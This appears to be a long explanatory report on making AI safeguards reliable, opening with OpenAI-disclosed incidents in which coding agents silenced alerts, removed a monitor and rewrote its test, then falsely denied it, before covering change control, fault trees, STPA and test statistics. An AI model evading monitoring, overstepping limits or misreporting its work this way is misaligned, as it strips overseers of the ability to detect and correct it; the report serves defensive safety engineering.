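On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its coding agents weakened safety monitoring during routine programming. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* cites a report on the company's Alignment Research Blog as the original account.

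In the first, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from the messaging service Slack into evaluation tasks, and told it not to post anything in Slack while searching. The software that processed the feedback included a misalignment monitor, which looks for AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the agent had processed 82 messages when the monitor failed to save its findings to a database and the work stopped. The researcher told the agent to use a different storage location and run the job again.

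The agent gave the repair to a subagent, a second agent that works under the first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the first agent initially decided that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts, and the subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision, and on its orders the subagent emptied the alert recipient lists and allowed results to be saved only if the alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording findings, so a check that it was running would have passed, but the alerts no longer reached OpenAI's security team. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

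In the second incident, on 6 October, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy a serving path, the code that delivers a model's answers, from an existing example. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it loosened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents took this as permission to leave the monitor out. The migration removed the monitor and replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.

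Astra reported the work as finished without mentioning this. When the user asked about the monitor, it replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor" (quoted in The News International, *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*). OpenAI calls the denial false. As at PocketOS, the agent's own account was poor evidence of what it had done.

Both monitors belonged to software that the agents were editing, although The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes the second agent as removing "its own monitor". OpenAI watches its internal coding agents separately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) explains that this monitoring runs through the service that handles their requests to the model, outside an agent's direct control. That may be why OpenAI detected both incidents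 on the day they happened.

The distinction partly addresses a warning from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, who is reported by EconoTimes as saying that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can disable it. But OpenAI also reported several cases in which a monitored agent had launched other software with monitoring switched off. If that software runs a second agent, nobody is monitoring it. The risk is especially high in evaluations because OpenAI does not require monitoring for tests of models comparable to GPT-6 Luna.

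OpenAI rated neither incident P0, its highest severity and the only one that pages the security team at once, and no system stopped either run automatically. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that after the September escape, OpenAI had found that its monitor gave some similar cases a lower severity than expected. Some alerts had also been misread, because an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was taken to mean that it had not reached an outside service. Even a correct detection may reach a person too late if its severity rating is too low.

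OpenAI says "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. The company plans to compare their behaviour in paired tests, rerun them from the same point in a task, and examine their internal activity. Better instructions might help if the models don't understand, but much less if they tend to evade monitoring. Removing an agent's ability to change the monitor should work in either case.

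More training alone is unlikely to be enough. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, Astra would receive about as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol did if it were given twice as many tasks.

### Writing down what each part assumes

An interface contract states what each component supplies, what it assumes about the others, and what happens if an assumption is false. The most useful contracts are those a program can check. At CrowdStrike, comparing the number of values one part supplied with the number the other expected would have exposed the mismatch before release.

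For a monitored pipeline, the contract might allow work to run only while the monitor is active, its findings are being saved, and at least one person on duty is on the alert list. A small program outside the pipeline can check these conditions before the work starts and every minute afterwards, and stop the work if any of them fails. OpenAI is developing something similar but has given no timetable. Each category of work would need a safety case that sets out its monitoring requirements, and work that failed to meet them would stop automatically.

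The contract should also name the version of any outside model, because a supplier can substitute another without much notice, as happened to one of the AI judges in Yang's tests.

Instructions passed between agents need the same care. If each handover has a 2 per cent chance of weakening a safety requirement, the chance of weakening over five handovers is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. The software that starts a subagent should therefore copy such requirements word for word instead of letting the agent paraphrase them. People can help by stating the scope of their instructions. "Do not post in Slack, but leave safety alerts on" would have removed the ambiguity on 3 October, though an agent might still have ignored it.

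### Changes that need a second person

The Astra agent changed both the monitor and the test that checked it. A test protects a safeguard only if whoever changes the safeguard can't also rewrite the test to match the change. An agent should be able to read the safety code and its tests but have no credential to change them, and any change should need approval from a person who didn't write it. Settings need the same protection, since on 3 October emptying a list of recipients was enough to cut off the alerts.

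OpenAI has strengthened Auto-Review, an automatic reviewer that it requires for all internal use of its coding agents. It now has specific instructions to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. But OpenAI had already expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, and both changes happened anyway. If the reviewer is an AI model, it may read an ambiguous instruction the same way the agent did, as when Astra and its subagent both misread "as appropriate".

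A fixed rule could hold every change to protected files until a named person approves it, which would be harder to get past by persuasion. If a company makes 2,000 changes a week, 1 per cent of them touch these files and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take five hours a week. The rule can still miss a new serving path that never calls the monitor, because adding the path need not change a protected file. The program that checks the contract at runtime should catch that.

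Change control should cover people and procedures as well as code. Uber's decision to use one operator instead of two deserved at least as much scrutiny as a new version of the braking software. Reviewers should also check which other changes have relied on the same remaining safeguard.

### Following an alert to a person

An alert may depend on six steps. The monitor records a finding, rates it, identifies the right recipient and sends a message, then the recipient's phone rings and the recipient reads the message. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six work only about 94 per cent of the time.

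Staff can test the whole alert route by planting a harmless finding and waiting for the person on duty to acknowledge it. The test should use the same severity rating and recipient list as a real finding, because a separate test route could work while the real one is broken. Some tests should run at night. Testing too often would teach people to ignore alerts, so one test a week at an unpredictable time may be a reasonable compromise. If nobody acknowledges the test, the agent should pause until somebody repairs the route.

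In Tyler, an interlock based on the same principle might have prevented the second dose by blocking treatment until the operator had confirmed that the camera and intercom were working. It would not have corrected the first dose.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a change goes to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1 per cent of those 8.5 million computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. Every hour of waiting leaves a security company's customers open to a new attack, but crashes on this scale would show up within minutes, so even a short wait would have prevented most of the damage.

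Quiet failures are harder to catch this way. Suppose the software company gives 5 per cent of its agents a new version of the action gate, which mistakenly approves everything. Across all the agents there are 20 wrong deletions a year, so in a one-week trial the expected number is

20 × 0.05 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.02.

The trial would almost certainly end without an incident, and the agents would run more smoothly than before because nothing would block them. The company therefore has to include its own test deletions in the trial.

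OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed to work for long periods after the model got around restrictions that earlier tests had not covered. Engineers built new safeguards and tested them by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI restored limited access.

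The replay was useful but not conclusive, because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI rated every missed action as low-severity, including a command that would have tried to end every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. That command did no damage only because it timed out. A rating based on the damage it could have done might have been higher.

Rollback means restoring the previous version when a change goes wrong. It must work even if the new version has failed completely. CrowdStrike's remote correction did not work on computers that kept crashing. A computer could, for instance, restore the last working version automatically after two failed starts. Restoring only one component can also create a new mismatch. If the new agent sends commands in a format that the old gate can't read, staff have to restore the old agent and the old gate together,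 and they should rehearse this beforehand.

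## Finding single points of failure before an accident

Tests and interface contracts cover only the dangers someone has already thought of. Engineers have systematic methods for finding others, and three of them suit AI safeguards. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system, fault tree analysis from the harm, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis from the commands meant to keep the system safe.

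One small system is enough to compare these methods. An agent tests software in a sandbox. A firewall blocks the agent's traffic to the internet, but a package service is allowed to download libraries for it. A monitor reads the agent's actions and alerts a person on call, who can stop the run. These safeguards are meant to prevent the agent from getting out of the sandbox and damaging another company's systems.

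### Starting from the parts

The US military published a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a typical version in six steps. The team lists what the system has to do, how each part could fail, what would cause each failure, and what effects the failure would have, first locally and then on the whole system. It then scores the failures and proposes remedies. Four rows of an FMEA for the example might look like this:

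| Part | Failure | Effect | Detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | A wrong setting lets all traffic out | The agent can reach the internet, but the monitor alerts the person on call | None until somebody tests the firewall | Test it from inside the sandbox before each run |
| Package service | The agent takes control of it | The agent can reach the internet through it, but the monitor alerts the person on call | A new administrator account appears in the service's records | Fill the package store in advance and disconnect it from the internet |
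| Alert channel | An alert does not arrive | Nobody responds, but the firewall still blocks the agent | None, because a lost alert looks like a quiet day | Send test alerts, and pause the run if nobody acknowledges one |
| Person on call | They mistake an escape for normal activity | The run continues, but the firewall still blocks the agent | A later review of the records | Hold drills with a staged escape |

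Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding single points of failure, provided they are on the list of parts. Suppose one administrator account controls both the firewall and the monitor. The row for that account would show that one mistake can open the firewall and silence the alerts, with no safeguard listed to offset it. But a team that took its list of parts from a network diagram might leave the account out, because such diagrams seldom show accounts.

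A bigger gap is that the table leaves out combinations of failures. Each row assumes that everything else works, so in every row another part prevents the harm. Yet four of the six possible pairs of these failures would let the agent do damage, because they combine a fault in the barrier with a fault in the response. The team could add rows for pairs, but a system with 50 possible failures has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

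Teams often don have time for every remedy, so many rank the rows by a risk priority number. They score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. The administrator account might get 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, and an alert that arrives a few minutes late might get 5 × 6 × 4 = 120. The team would then fix the late alerts first, even though the account can cause the harm by itself.

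Multiplying the scores is unsound because they are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the product of the scores in their joint FMEA handbook with priority ratings that give most weight to severity.

Language models can help draft these tables. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that they speed up the work and suggest additional failures, but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. A team can therefore use a model to add failures to its list, but people should rank them.

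### Starting from the harm

Fault tree analysis examines how combinations of events can cause harm. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works down to the events that could cause it, joining them with an OR gate if any one of them is enough or an AND gate if all of them have to happen.

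The tree for the sandbox fits in three lines. The probabilities are invented and apply to one escape attempt by the agent. Real ones have to come from tests and incident records.

harm = shared administrator fault (0.001) OR (open barrier AND failed response)

open barrier = wrong setting (0.01) OR compromised service (0.02)

failed response = lost alert (0.05) OR wrong human decision (0.1)

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It lists convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight OR targeted delivery OR amplification by a platform, without the brackets needed to show which events are sufficient on their own. If AND takes precedence over OR, as it usually does, amplification alone would destabilise the election, which is almost certainly not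 the intended meaning.

The analyst uses the fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. A set with only one event is a single point of failure. If the events in a set are independent, the set's probability is the product of their probabilities.

| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared administrator fault | 0.001 | 18% |
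| Wrong setting and lost alert | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 9% |
| Wrong setting and wrong human decision | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 18% |
| Compromised service and lost alert | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 18% |
| Compromised service and wrong human decision | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 36% |

The probabilities of the five sets add up to 0.0055. This is slightly above the exact figure of 0.0053 because it counts some occasions twice, such as when a wrong setting and a compromised service coincide. The difference is usually negligible when the probabilities are small. If the agent tries to get out 20 times a year, the company can expect harm about once every nine years.

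Wrong human decisions appear in two sets that together account for more than half of the total, so they contribute more than the single point of failure, the shared administrator fault. Halving the chance of a wrong decision would lower the total to 0.0040, whereas removing the administrator fault would lower it only to 0.0045. An engineer who looked only for single points of failure would fix the administrator fault first, even though that repair is less useful.

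Now suppose the company adds a second monitor, with its own alert channel and its own person on call. If the new route is independent of the first and has the same chances of failure, both routes have to fail before the response fails. The total becomes

(0.01 + 0.02) × (0.05 + 0.1)² + 0.001 ≈ 0.0017.

Harm is now less than a third as likely, and the shared administrator fault makes up about 60 per cent of the remaining risk. A third route would lower the total only to 0.0011, and adding more monitors could never bring it below 0.001. Giving the firewall and the monitors separate administrators is now the better next step. The shared fault corresponds to the failures that the beta factor represents in a redundant pair.

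The result depends on the second route being truly separate. If both monitors alert the same person, one wrong decision defeats both, and the total is

0.03 × (0.05² + 0.1) + 0.001 ≈ 0.0041.

The company would have paid for a second monitor that removed only about a quarter of the risk. Analysts often make this mistake in large trees, where the same person or power supply may appear under several names on different branches.

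The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't learn from its attempts, unlike the phishing attackers whom Touzet and colleagues give as an example.

Defenders can also read a tree in reverse to find what they must prevent. In the example, it would be enough to prevent the shared fault and either both barrier faults or both response faults. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to agents and concludes that one reliable external authorisation gate could block every route to harm in its model.

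### Starting from the commands

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents with Clark Turner, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The method treats safety as a control problem. Controllers, which may be people, programs or departments, give commands to keep a system within safe limits and rely on feedback about what the system is doing.

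*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four steps of STPA. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Next, they draw a diagram showing who controls what and what feedback they receive. They then work out how each command could be unsafe, and finally look for the causes.

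A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when the system needs it, it does harm when given, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or not long enough. The command that stops the agent might be unsafe in these ways:

| Unsafe stop command | What happens | False belief or missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The person on call lets the run continue after an escape | They think the traffic is part of a hacking test |
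| Given needlessly | They stop a harmless run, and colleagues take the next alert less seriously | The alert doesn't include what the agent was doing |
| Late | They stop the run after the agent has damaged another company's system | The alert waited behind hundreds of routine ones |
| Wrongly withdrawn | They let the run restart while a route to the internet is still open | They think that closing the known route has sealed the sandbox |

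The last row describes what OpenAI did on 7 July 2026, when it restarted its tests after rebuilding the package service. FMEA could easily miss this danger because no part has to break. The alert may have arrived, and the stop command may have worked.

Analysts also consider correct commands that have no effect. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, list several ways this could happen with a coding agent. Staff might stop the wrong copy of the agent, or programs the agent had started might keep running after it stopped. They might withdraw a permission while a credential issued earlier still worked. The stop command might also work only if the agent cooperated, so it would not stop an agent that had frozen.

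Each cause then leads to a requirement. For the wrongly withdrawn stop, the company might repeat its sandbox test before every restart. For the late stop, it might send serious alerts through a separate queue. These remedies are more specific than the one in the FMEA table, which was to drill the person on call without establishing why that person might decide wrongly.

### The dispute over component failures

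In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson argues that methods based on component failure miss accidents in which no component fails. The PocketOS deletion, in which Railway's API worked as documented, is one such accident.

Carlucci and colleagues rejected both FMEA and fault trees. They argue that FMEA catalogues the failures of individual components, and that a fault tree assumes a clear triggering event. There may be no such event if people lose control of a system gradually, for example because exceptions to the rules accumulate over months.

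Defenders of fault trees can reply that the method doesn't limit a tree to broken parts. The tree for the sandbox already includes a wrong setting and a wrong human decision, and an analyst could add a premature restart. On this view, leaving programming errors out of the Therac-25 fault tree was the analysts' mistake, not a flaw in the method.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what each method leads people to notice. A fault tree can represent a premature restart, but it doesn't prompt the analyst to think of one. STPA does, because it requires the analyst to consider how long each command should last. This is an advantage when a system is new and there is no list of past accidents to work from.

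Fault trees help people decide what to repair first. Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to compare scenarios, find the steps where a safeguard would help most, and state how uncertain an estimate is. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

STPA can produce a long list of scenarios without ranking them. Carlucci and colleagues studied a simple arrangement of three controllers and obtained about 250 scenarios, which they grouped into 35 types. They chose not to rank them because estimates based on public documents would have falsely appeared to be grounded in data. Mylius points out that analysts can trace each unsafe command to the losses it could cause and start with the worst, which ranks the scenarios by severity but not by likelihood.

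Whether quantitative estimates are useful depends on the harm. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there is no established way to break a catastrophic loss of control into steps, and no past case from which to calculate a rate. They contrast this with cyberattacks, for which analysts have a standard list of steps and decades of records. Their objection is persuasive for catastrophes, but much less so for the parts of an ordinary safeguard, because failures such as lost alerts and wrong firewall settings happen often enough to be counted.

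Studies that compare the methods directly don't settle the dispute. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door, a braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA led them to a wider range of safety requirements but took beginners longer. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results from both. Both studies are small. Since the analysts can affect the result as much as the method does, one comparison on one system is weak evidence either way.

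### What STPA has found in AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical research agent inside an AI company, with theft of the company's code as the loss to prevent. He traced one unsafe command, a late shutdown, to pressure to finish important research, a false belief that closer monitoring would be enough, and security staff who lacked the authority to insist. In another scenario, a command to clear the agent's memory failed because of a software bug, and nothing checked whether it had worked.

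A published outline of the safety argument for the same system did not explicitly state some of these causes. However, the outline was not meant to be complete, so this was not a fair comparison between STPA and another method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

The best evidence that the method is worth the effort comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, which Mylius cites. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found several defects. Google concluded that finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is the company's own judgment, made in hindsight, and the pilot did not concern AI safeguards.

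Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled a table of causes for analysts to consult when applying STPA to a system that contains AI. They expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI system can act much faster than the people controlling it. They also consider a kill switch that works only if the AI system complies. A system with goals its designers did not intend may comply only when stopping doesn't interfere with those goals.

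The paper applies the table to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. It leaves out groups of interacting agents and people who deliberately undermine the controls, and it doesn't claim that the table is complete or better than the alternatives.

Carlucci and colleagues went further by combining STPA with two related methods to study a coding agent at an imaginary AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. Using STPA, they identified stop commands that came too late, either because the company's procedure was slow or because a warning was slow to reach the person who needed it.

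They used the second method to look for gaps in the developers' published safety rules. Four duties, including pausing or restricting a model, had no named owner. The documents named somebody who could approve early internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could cut that use back. The companies may have assigned these duties without saying so publicly. If they haven't, each employee may assume somebody else will stop the model.

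The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is a way to trace how normal variations in everyday work can add up to an accident. In the system analyzed, one set of company policies governed the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. If managers relaxed those policies under pressure to work faster, all four safeguards would weaken together. This common-cause failure would be hard to find with an FMEA because every part would still be following the current policy.

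They also found a weakness in code review. The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and may check the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently. Hiding the explanation until the reviewer has formed a first opinion might help, though it would slow reviews.

Carlucci and colleagues published their paper in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Several of their scenarios resemble what happened, including the delayed warnings and the programs that survived a shutdown. The resemblance is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a list of 35 general scenarios will match parts of almost any incident. The researchers also had no operational data to check whether the problems existed at a real company.

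The three projects are also less independent than they appear. Fillingham worked on two of them, and Mylius gave advice or comments on the two he did not write. None of the projects applied a fault tree or FMEA to the same system for comparison. They give good reasons to try STPA at an AI company, but they don't show that it finds more than the older methods would.

### Using the methods together

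A company doesn't have to choose one method. In the sandbox example, STPA revealed that staff might restart the run while a route was still open. Suppose this is true on 3 per cent of the occasions when the agent tries to get out. In the fault tree, the premature restart becomes a third event under the OR gate for an open barrier, and the original total of 0.0055 becomes

(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03) × (0.05 + 0.1) + 0.001 = 0.010.

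One missing event had made the system look almost twice as safe as it was, and more precise estimates for the other five events would not have corrected this. It therefore makes sense to use STPA first to collect events, and then a fault tree to see which combinations matter most. FMEA helps check that nobody has forgotten a part, such as an administrator account or a staff rota.

The work can start small. Mylius recommends that a company assign one or two people to a single threat, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. The people doing the analysis should talk to those who run the system, who may know about shared credentials or silenced alerts that no diagram shows. They should also repeat the analysis whenever the company changes the model, the agent's tools or the people on call, since any of these changes can create a new cut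 set.

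## Measuring how reliable a safeguard is

The probabilities in the sandbox's fault tree were invented. To estimate real ones, a company can count failures in service, run tests, or calculate from the known failure rates of parts. All three methods have limits, and a probability as low as 0.0001 is hard to justify.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor that detects a danger to the part that acts on it, so a function with an excellent sensor can't reach a high level if its valve tends to stick. A function needed no more than once a year is classed as low-demand, and the standard limits its average probability of failure on demand. The last column of the table gives the number of failure-free tests needed to support the upper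 limit of each level. This column is not part of the standard and uses a formula derived below.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 30,000 |

The required level depends on how often the danger arises and how much harm people will accept. Suppose permissions block most wrong deletions, so that only one reaches the action gate every two years, and the company will accept one harmful deletion a century. The gate may then fail on at most 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of its demands, which is level 1.

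The original gate faced 20 wrong deletions a year and missed one in 100. This table doesn't apply to a safeguard that is needed so often. For such functions, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 allows at most one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The gate lets a wrong deletion through every five years on average, so it doesn't reach level 1, even though its miss rate of 0.01 would look good in the table.

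These calculations cover random hardware failures but not human mistakes, such as a programmer misreading a specification, because there is no rate to look up for those. The standard therefore also requires a controlled development process, with traceable requirements, reviews, tests at each stage and control of changes. The requirements are stricter at higher levels. An independent person may assess a level 1 function, but an independent organisation must assess a level 4 function.

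This is a compromise, because there is little evidence that software written under the level 3 rules fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The rules make mistakes rarer and easier to find, and the level indicates how much care the developers took.

IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries, has a rule for equipment that was not developed this way. Analysts may count an ordinary control system as a protective layer, but they may not assume that it fails on fewer than one demand in ten. The same limit would be a sensible starting point for an AI judge. In Yang's tests, the Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions, so even assuming a one-in-ten failure rate would have slightly overstated their reliability.

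### Proof tests and the faults they miss

A proof test exercises a safeguard to reveal latent failures. The earlier formula for one channel, LT/2, assumed that a test every T years finds every failure. Real tests find only a share of them, called the coverage, C. The others last until a real demand exposes them or until staff replace or completely overhaul the safeguard after M years. The average probability of failure on demand is then about

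C × LT/2 + (1 − C) × LM/2.

With L = 0.02 a year, as before, a coverage of 90 per cent and an overhaul every ten years, this gives

yearly tests: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019

monthly tests: 0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.011.

Testing monthly instead of yearly reduces the figure by less than half. Raising the yearly test's coverage to 99 per cent reduces it by about the same amount.

Tests often have low coverage because fuller tests would be inconvenient. Plant operators sometimes test an emergency valve by closing it only partway, because closing it fully would stop production. This test shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it seals. Likewise, if a Railway customer had tested the undo function only through the dashboard, the test would have passed every time, even though deletions through the API were permanent.

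Tests can also cause failures. If staff forget to switch the gate back on after one test in 200, and nobody notices until the next test, this adds 0.005 to the probability that the gate fails when needed, however often they test.

For software, a proof test after each change is more useful than one on a fixed date. If a bug was there on the first day, the same test is no more likely to find it a year later. But the program's environment changes as passwords expire, people edit settings and suppliers replace models.

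### The 3/n bound

Suppose a gate blocks all n dangerous commands in a test. If its true probability of failure is p, and the commands are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

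p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the safeguard's failure probability is below 0.01. Claiming a probability below 0.0001 with the same confidence requires about 30,000 such tests. Even if a check had caught all 560 dangerous actions in Yang's collection, the result would have supported only a claim that its failure probability was below about 0.005.

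A small test can make a mediocre gate look more reliable than it is. A gate that misses one command in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of passing 500 tests without a failure.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the claim of 0.0001 would then take roughly 47,000 tests. Developers will usually want to repair the fault, but the repair creates a new version. Strictly speaking, the test count then starts again, because the repair may have introduced another fault.

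The tests also have to resemble real demands, and somebody has to notice every failure. If the company reaches 30,000 tests by generating 100 variants of each of 300 commands, and the gate treats all variants of a command alike, the company has effectively run 300 tests and the bound is 0.01.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, a program would need three billion failure-free hours of testing to support that figure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years.

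In the 1993 version of their paper on life-critical software, Butler and Finelli examined the main ways around this. One is a reliability growth model, which predicts how reliable a program will become from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove bugs. They found that such models still need far too much testing when the target is this high. Another is to combine separately written versions of a program but, as described earlier, no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently.

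Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a person should believe after watching a program run without failure. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about its reliability, and sees it run for a certain time, should give it only about an even chance of running as long again. A similar calculation works for demands. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the outset, then after n failure-free demands the chance of another n is

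(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2.

On the same assumption, a company needs nearly 2,000 tests without a failure to be 99 per cent sure that its safeguard will work for all 20 of next year's wrong deletions.

A person who starts with a strong belief in the program can end with a stronger one. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of this initial belief, including good development practice, experience with earlier products and mathematical proof. They judged that none could close the gap between what testing shows and a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

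Airliner software has since run for hundreds of millions of flight hours, which is evidence of its reliability. But regulators had to decide whether the aircraft could carry passengers before that evidence existed.

Many AI safeguards only need a failure probability of about 0.01 or 0.001, which a scripted test can demonstrate overnight. If the potential harm requires a figure like 0.000001, the designers should rearrange the system so that no single program has to be that reliable, for example by adding a channel simple enough to be possibly perfect.

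### Why figures for AI safeguards expire

The demands on an action gate change because the agent's tasks, tools and users keep changing, unlike the demands on a chemical plant's pressure valve, which stay much the same from year to year. The gate's miss rate can therefore rise even if the gate itself stays the same. Suppose a gate misses 0.1 per cent of simple wrong deletions and 5 per cent of complicated ones. If it is tested on wrong deletions of which one in ten is complicated, it misses about 0.6 per cent of the test deletions. If people then give the agent harder work, and half of its wrong deletions are complicated, the gate misses about 2.6 per cent.

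Longer tasks can cause such a shift because persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

Each update to an agent's model shortens the record available for judging a safeguard. If a company replaces the model every two months, each version will produce only about three of the 20 wrong deletions a year. Even if the safeguard stops all three, the upper bound on its failure probability is 63 per cent, which is almost no information. The company therefore has to rely on tests that it can repeat for each version. Evidence about permissions stays valid longer than evidence about a judge, because the database service refuses a command in the same way whichever model sent it.

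The biggest difficulty is measuring reliability against an agent that searches for commands the safeguard misses. If a certain deletion can be written in 100,000 ways and the gate misses exactly one, there is a 74 per cent chance that 30,000 random tests will find no misses. The company would then correctly conclude that the gate misses fewer than one random command in 10,000. But an agent that tried ten variants a second would find the one that gets through in less than three hours.

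Random tests can't support a failure probability against such an agent, however many are run. The company can only report how hard people tried to defeat the safeguard. "A team of four, using our strongest model, failed to get past the gate in two weeks" is useful evidence, but it becomes weaker when a stronger model arrives. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Engineers can avoid this problem when testing a gate by having a script issue the dangerous commands, but not when measuring how often the agent would issue them.

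### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers would build services that could survive losing a server.

To test an action gate, staff could stop the program, delay its answers by a minute, let its password expire, or send it a reply that it can't read. A fail-closed gate should block the agent each time. To test a monitor, staff could fill the disk where it saves its findings. On 3 October, after a similar failure to save findings at OpenAI, an agent repaired the job by silencing the alerts. Injecting such a fault on purpose would have let staff watch how agents respond to a broken monitor.

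The 3/n bound assumes a random sample, so it does not apply to injected faults that staff chose. If a gate fails safely after all 60 such faults, the result does not justify claiming 95 per cent confidence that the gate handles at least 95 per cent of faults. Fault injection is mainly a way of finding particular weaknesses, and a team that finds none should try different faults before concluding that the gate is reliable.

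Harmless test actions are better suited to measurement because a company can keep sending them while the system runs, whereas an acceptance test uses them only once, at handover. Tests that involve people limit the sample size. One unannounced alert a week gives 52 a year, and if the people on call acknowledge all of them, the upper bound on missed alerts is still nearly 6 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take about six years. It therefore makes sense to test the automatic steps thousands of times and the human step once a week, then add the two bounds. If 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate of the automatic steps below 0.1 per cent, almost all of the remaining uncertainty is about the human step.

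Testing a system with one layer removed reveals problems that a test of the complete system misses. It applies the single-failure criterion to a working system instead of a diagram. When the gate blocks nearly everything, the permissions behind it are rarely used, and a fault in them may go unnoticed for years. Staff can switch off the gate in a copy of the system, send the usual wrong deletions and count how many the permissions stop. They then restore the gate and repeat the test with another layer removed.

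Testing safeguards by removing a layer is dangerous if the other layers are documented but not in place. In OpenAI's July tests, other layers were missing, so containment depended on the sandbox alone. Staff should remove only one layer at a time, after confirming that the others work.

### Testing by OpenAI's own agents

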